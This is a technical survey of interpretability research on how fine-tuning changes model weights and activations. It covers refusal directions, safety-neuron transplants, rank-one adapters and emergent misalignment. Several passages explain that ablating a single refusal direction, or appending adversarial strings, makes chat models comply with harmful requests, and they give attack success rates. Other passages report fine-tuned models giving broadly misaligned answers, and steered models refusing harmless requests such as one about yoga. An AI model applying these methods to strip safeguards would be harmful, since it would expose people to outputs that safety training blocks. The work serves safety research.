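In Llama 2 7B, the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks write to the residual stream. Together they hold about 2.1 billion weights, nearly a third of the model, while r is only 4,096 numbers. For a typical direction, the edit would change each weight by roughly 1/64 of the average weight's size. That is usually enough to survive rounding to bfloat16, so a comparison of the two models would show more than a billion changed weights but not how simple the edit was.

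A weight change can therefore be sparse without having a simple effect on the activations, and vice versa. Changing one entry of an output matrix is both sparse and simple. Removing a direction is also simple, but it changes many weights. Changing only the diagonal of a matrix is sparse, but its effect is not simple because it acts on every coordinate separately. Ordinary SFT is usually neither sparse nor simple, since it changes nearly all the weights and the change has close to full rank.

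### A single refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind for refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. When they removed this direction at every layer, the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. When they added it at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

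Removing the direction from the activations gives exactly the same model behaviour as removing it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so the same edit can be described as a change to one direction or to billions of weights.

The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, though scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

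The paper's title overstates the result for Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues also tested the models on 159 harmful requests, using a classifier to judge the answers. Without a system prompt, removing the direction raised attack success to between 61% and 80% in the three Llama 2 models. With the usual system prompt, the success rate was only 4% to 23%. In the Qwen models, it was 75% to 84% with or without a system prompt. Llama 2 must therefore have some way of refusing with that prompt that doesn't need this direction.

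Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. In the smallest Qwen model, they added a string of text to requests that stops the model from refusing. The string suppressed the direction, and the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. So these heads seem to write the direction using information from the request.

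### Several refusal directions

An average difference gives only one direction at a time. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for directions that suppress refusal of harmful requests when removed, cause refusal of harmless requests when added, and otherwise leave the model's answers unchanged.

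In the activations of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, researchers found sets of up to five directions that control refusal and are at right angles to each other. Combining a set's directions in any positive amounts gave more directions that controlled refusal, but these became less reliable as the sets grew, especially in small models.

Two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the other often became weaker in later layers, because the network's non-linear steps mix them. They therefore ran a stricter search for directions that keep their strength at every layer when one of the others is removed, and found several. Each new one suppressed refusal less well than the last, but all did clearly better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised attack success, and removing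 four or more worked better than removing the single direction computed from the averages.

These directions seem to make separate contributions that add up, rather than serve as complete backups, since removing any one of them weakens refusal. A gradient search could find directions that the model never uses in practice. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for added text that would suppress one of the independent directions. The text they found defeated refusal 36% of the time, so ordinary input can reach at least that direction.

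*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction in the model's activations, but steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core that all the kinds share, with further components shaping the style of each refusal.

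All of this is compatible with the overlapping activation subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues found, because a direction can still separate the two kinds of prompt when their subspaces overlap.

### Transplanting the activations of safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues transplanted activations instead of weights. They used SFT to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then DPO to train them on safety. For each model, they ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the SFT and DPO versions. They then ran the two versions side by side and, at each new token, copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons from the DPO version into the SFT version.

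Copying about 20,000 neurons into the SFT models made them much safer, and Chen and colleagues report that this restores over 90% of the safety performance. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The 90% figure seems to be a share of the safety score, whose zero point is arbitrary, so the table gives the share of the safety gain instead, calculated from the paper's average scores on two sets of harmful requests. The last column shows the result of copying the neurons into the original model, before any fine-tuning.

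| Model | Share of neurons copied | Into SFT model, BeaverTails | Into SFT model, HarmBench | Into original model, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | 102% | 81% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 97% | 82% | 66% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 81% | 71% | 63% |

The transplant recovers most of the gain everywhere, but less of it on HarmBench, where the requests come from a different source.

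A successful transplant does not show that safety training changed the weights of these neurons. An activation in layer 20 depends on what the first 19 layers computed, so copying it also copies the effects of weight changes in those layers.

The training method also made this result more likely. Chen and colleagues trained only one multiplier for each MLP neuron, so training could only strengthen or weaken neurons. Llama 2 has about 350,000 of these multipliers. Each one rescales 4,096 outgoing weights, so making the same change directly in the weights would alter about 1.4 billion of them. Chen and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, in which safety might depend on different neurons.

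They then trained other copies of the models to be helpful and found that about 15,000 of the important neurons were the same as in the safe models. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safe one made it more helpful and less safe in all three cases, and copying in the other direction did the opposite. Safety and helpfulness seem to depend on different activations of the same neurons, so knowing which neurons matter is not enough to separate the two.

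### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

Another approach is to force fine-tuning to make a simple change and see how much it can achieve. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B and 1,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek R1. They gave each weight matrix a LoRA adapter of rank one, which adds

b (aᵀx)

to the matrix's output, where x is the input and a and b are trained vectors. The single number aᵀx measures how well the input matches a. With seven matrices in each of 64 layers, the adapters supply 448 such signals at every token.

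Full fine-tuning raised the score on a set of competition problems from 23% to 60%. The adapters raised it to 50%, recovering 73% of the gain, and they recovered 86% and 90% of the gain on two other benchmarks. The number of trained parameters in the adapters is less than 0.03% of the number of weights in the model.

Some signals were easy to interpret, such as one that was strong at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. A language model classified 22% of the adapter signals as having one clear meaning, roughly the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. This test was strict, because all the examples where a signal was strongest had to fit one specific explanation. Most neurons do not have a single function by this standard, but a test of whether each has one main function could give a much higher share.

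Ward and colleagues could not show that individual signals control reasoning. Steering with them had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack repeatedly. Removing whole groups of adapters gave clearer results. Without the attention adapters, the model still did better than the original, but without the MLP adapters it did badly on all three benchmarks.

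### Rank and emergent misalignment

A rank-one adapter does not necessarily learn a compressed version of what full fine-tuning would learn. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 examples of insecure code used to discover emergent misalignment. They then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code and measured the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

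| Update | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights trained | 0.3% |

The bad behaviour spread less when training could change the weights more freely. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update is too constrained to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a direction for general misbehaviour that the model already has. They found this direction by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. The share of the rank-32 update's squared size that lay along this direction was 3.7 times what chance would predict, compared with 1.7 times after training on secure code and 1.4 times after full fine-tuning on insecure code.

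The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Drake and Eberstadt built a similar direction without using their test answers, the weight update was not concentrated along it. Each LoRA row in the table comes from one training run, and the trend did not appear in the 7B or 14B model. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers in the 32B model, so emergent misalignment does not require low rank.

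The direction influences behaviour. Adding it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model gave 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Steering away from a direction during training can therefore fail to prevent a behaviour, even if the direction controls that behaviour in the finished model.

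Drake and Eberstadt credit Soligo and colleagues (2025) with an earlier version of the finding. Soligo's team took a misalignment direction from a rank-one adapter for a 14B Qwen model and removed it from that model and from two others fine-tuned from the same parent model.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) located the effect in a few attention heads. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they chose the five heads that moved the activations most towards misalignment. Three of the five were the same in all three copies. They then replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's outputs on the same text.

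| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent as before. The test had only nine questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Like Chen and colleagues' transplant, this transplant moves the results of earlier layers along with the heads' own contributions, so the weights responsible may be elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, removed individual weights before fine-tuning.

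### What narrow fine-tuning leaves in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studies 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice. It runs the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, then averages the difference in their activations at the middle layer.

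Of the 20 tokens that these differences favoured most, 20% to 80% were relevant to the subject of the training, depending on the model and the kind of training. An AI agent that could see this evidence and ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations did so in 39% of cases.

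The trace may be mostly overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the context. To test this, the experimenters replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. In one small Llama model, a tenth as much unrelated text as training text was enough, though the model also learned the false facts less well.

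Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so the result is weak evidence about refusal in ordinary chat models, which developers train on many subjects at once.

Sparse grafts seem to leave out some of what the fine-tuned model memorised. If the trace that fine-tuning leaves in activations also comes from overfitting, a graft should have a weaker trace than the fully fine-tuned model, even when the two are about equally accurate. A weaker trace would show that some of the widespread shift in activations is unnecessary for the skill.

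### Causal mediation of harmful output

The comparisons so far are mostly between a model before and after training. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, compared two prompts in the same model. They used pairs that differ in a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a weapon and one on making a book. While the model processed the harmful prompt, they replaced part of its activations with those from the harmless prompt. They measured the effect of the replacement as

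effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_replaced − P_harmless|

where each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and the bars add up the differences over the whole vocabulary. A positive effect means that the replacement moved the prediction towards the harmless one.

In six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the largest positive effects came from the late layers. Replacing late MLP blocks had an effect of about 0.15 out of a possible 2 in the 7B Qwen chat model, and about 0.05 in a 3B Llama chat model. Most attention blocks had almost no effect.

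The results by layer are hard to interpret. Copying a layer's complete output at every token should reproduce the harmless prediction at any layer, since everything afterwards depends on that output. But the middle layers had almost no effect and the last layer had a negative effect, so the actual replacement must have differed from this description.

Ganguli and Moraffah also conclude that a sparse set of neurons acts as a gate for harmful output, but their results are, if anything, evidence against this. Replacing such neurons should have a large effect, yet replacing small blocks of neurons had effects of around 0.0001, and most models had no significant peak in any layer. The prompts also differ in subject, with some about books and others about weapons, which may account for some of the measured effect.

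### Two readings of a small subset

There are two main explanations for why a few fine-tuned weights can be enough for a skill. The weights may activate mechanisms the model learned in pretraining. Or fine-tuning may make a redundant change throughout the network, and the chosen weights are just one sample of that change, large enough to produce the skill.

The refusal direction fits the switch reading, because moving the activations along one direction can turn a whole behaviour on or off. Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts fit it too, because they failed when the rest of the network was set to zero. On this reading, activations change everywhere because the few changed weights trigger many computations the network could already perform.

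On the sampling reading, activations change everywhere because fine-tuning changed the weights everywhere, and a sparse graft should reproduce only part of the change in activations. DARE supports this reading, since two different random tenths of a weight difference can usually each restore a skill. The existence of several independent refusal directions and the failure of freezing weights to protect refusal are also consistent with it.

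The answer may differ between models. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, cut models in two at a fixed layer and combined the early layers of one with the late layers of another. If the late layers of a fine-tuned model work equally well after the original early layers, they must be using information that the original model already computed. Zhou measured how much the fine-tuned late layers raised the score of the fine-tuned model's preferred token relative to the original model's choice, and compared the two cases:

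dependence = (gain after fine-tuned early layers) − (gain after original early layers)

For OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the gain from the fine-tuned late layers on mathematics prompts was 3.28 when they followed the fine-tuned early layers and 3.43 when they followed the original ones, so it hardly depended on fine-tuning's changes to the early layers. Across five general instruction-tuned models, the average gain was 2.44 with the fine-tuned early layers but only 0.76 with the original ones, so most of the effect needed changes in both halves.

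A controlled experiment suggests that the way a model learns a behaviour affects this dependence. Zhou trained models to give the same answers in the same formats, but requested the format either in plain language or with invented code words. In all six pairs of runs, the late layers depended more on the model's own early layers when it was trained on code words. The model already understands plain instructions, but has to learn what the code words mean during training. Mathematics and refusal could differ in the same way, depending on how much of the required ability the model already has.

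The two readings can also both be true. Fine-tuning could change many weights that each contribute weakly to activating the same existing mechanism, so that any large enough group of these changes would activate it.

### A test that would separate them

The test needs four versions of a model: the original, the fully fine-tuned one, a sparse graft, and a reset version. The reset version is the fine-tuned model with the chosen weights returned to their original values. All four read the same text, some of it from the fine-tuned task and some unrelated. At each layer, let d_full be the difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models, and d_graft the difference between the graft and the original. The share of the full change that the graft reproduces is

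share = (d_graft · d_full) / (d_full · d_full)

If d_full is (3, 4) and d_graft is (3, 0), the share is 9/25, or 36%.

If the skill depends only on the chosen weights, grafting their fine-tuned values into the original model should reproduce most of the activation change that full fine-tuning causes in later layers on task text. Resetting those weights in the fine-tuned model should remove both the skill and the activation change. If other weights can also produce the skill, resetting the chosen ones should leave both in place, and a second graft that shares no weights with the first should move the activations in a similar direction.

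The next step is to test whether the part of the change missing from the graft, d_full − d_graft, affects accuracy. In the example, this part is (0, 4). One could subtract it from the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer while the model does the task. If accuracy doesn't drop, the missing part was a by-product, at least at that layer. Conversely, adding it to the graft's activations on QNLI would show whether the missing shifts explain the 3.3-point accuracy gap between the graft and the fine-tuned model.

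These swaps should involve only part of the activations. Copying the whole residual stream from one model to another fixes everything the later layers receive, so the result shows only how the later weights differ. The test also needs the same controls as grafting: a random graft of the same size, and a graft found by searching the weight changes from an unrelated task.

No published study seems to have run the whole test, though several have run parts of it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Weight Patching*. They copied the fine-tuned weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time into a base model and measured how far this moved the activations along a direction for following instructions. They scored each component by how much of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models its weights closed. They then copied the same component's activations instead of its weights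 and compared the results.

The two rankings can differ because a component may pass on a signal it did not create. Sun and colleagues report that the weights that help create the instruction signal tend to be in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it. If refusal works the same way, a search based on activations could point to the middle of the network when the relevant weight changes are nearer the start. But their measure follows one direction at one layer, so it can't show how much of the overall change in activations a sparse graft reproduces.

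Other work swaps activations without a sparse graft. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) exchanges activations between a base model and a preference-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measures the effect on the model's preference for the better answer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copies only the main directions of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. Copying 16 directions at one layer brought the base model to about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This suggests the useful part of a widespread change can be simple, but those directions came from the fully fine-tuned model. Repeating the measurement with a sparse graft would show whether a few thousand weights produce the same 16 directions or improve performance another way.
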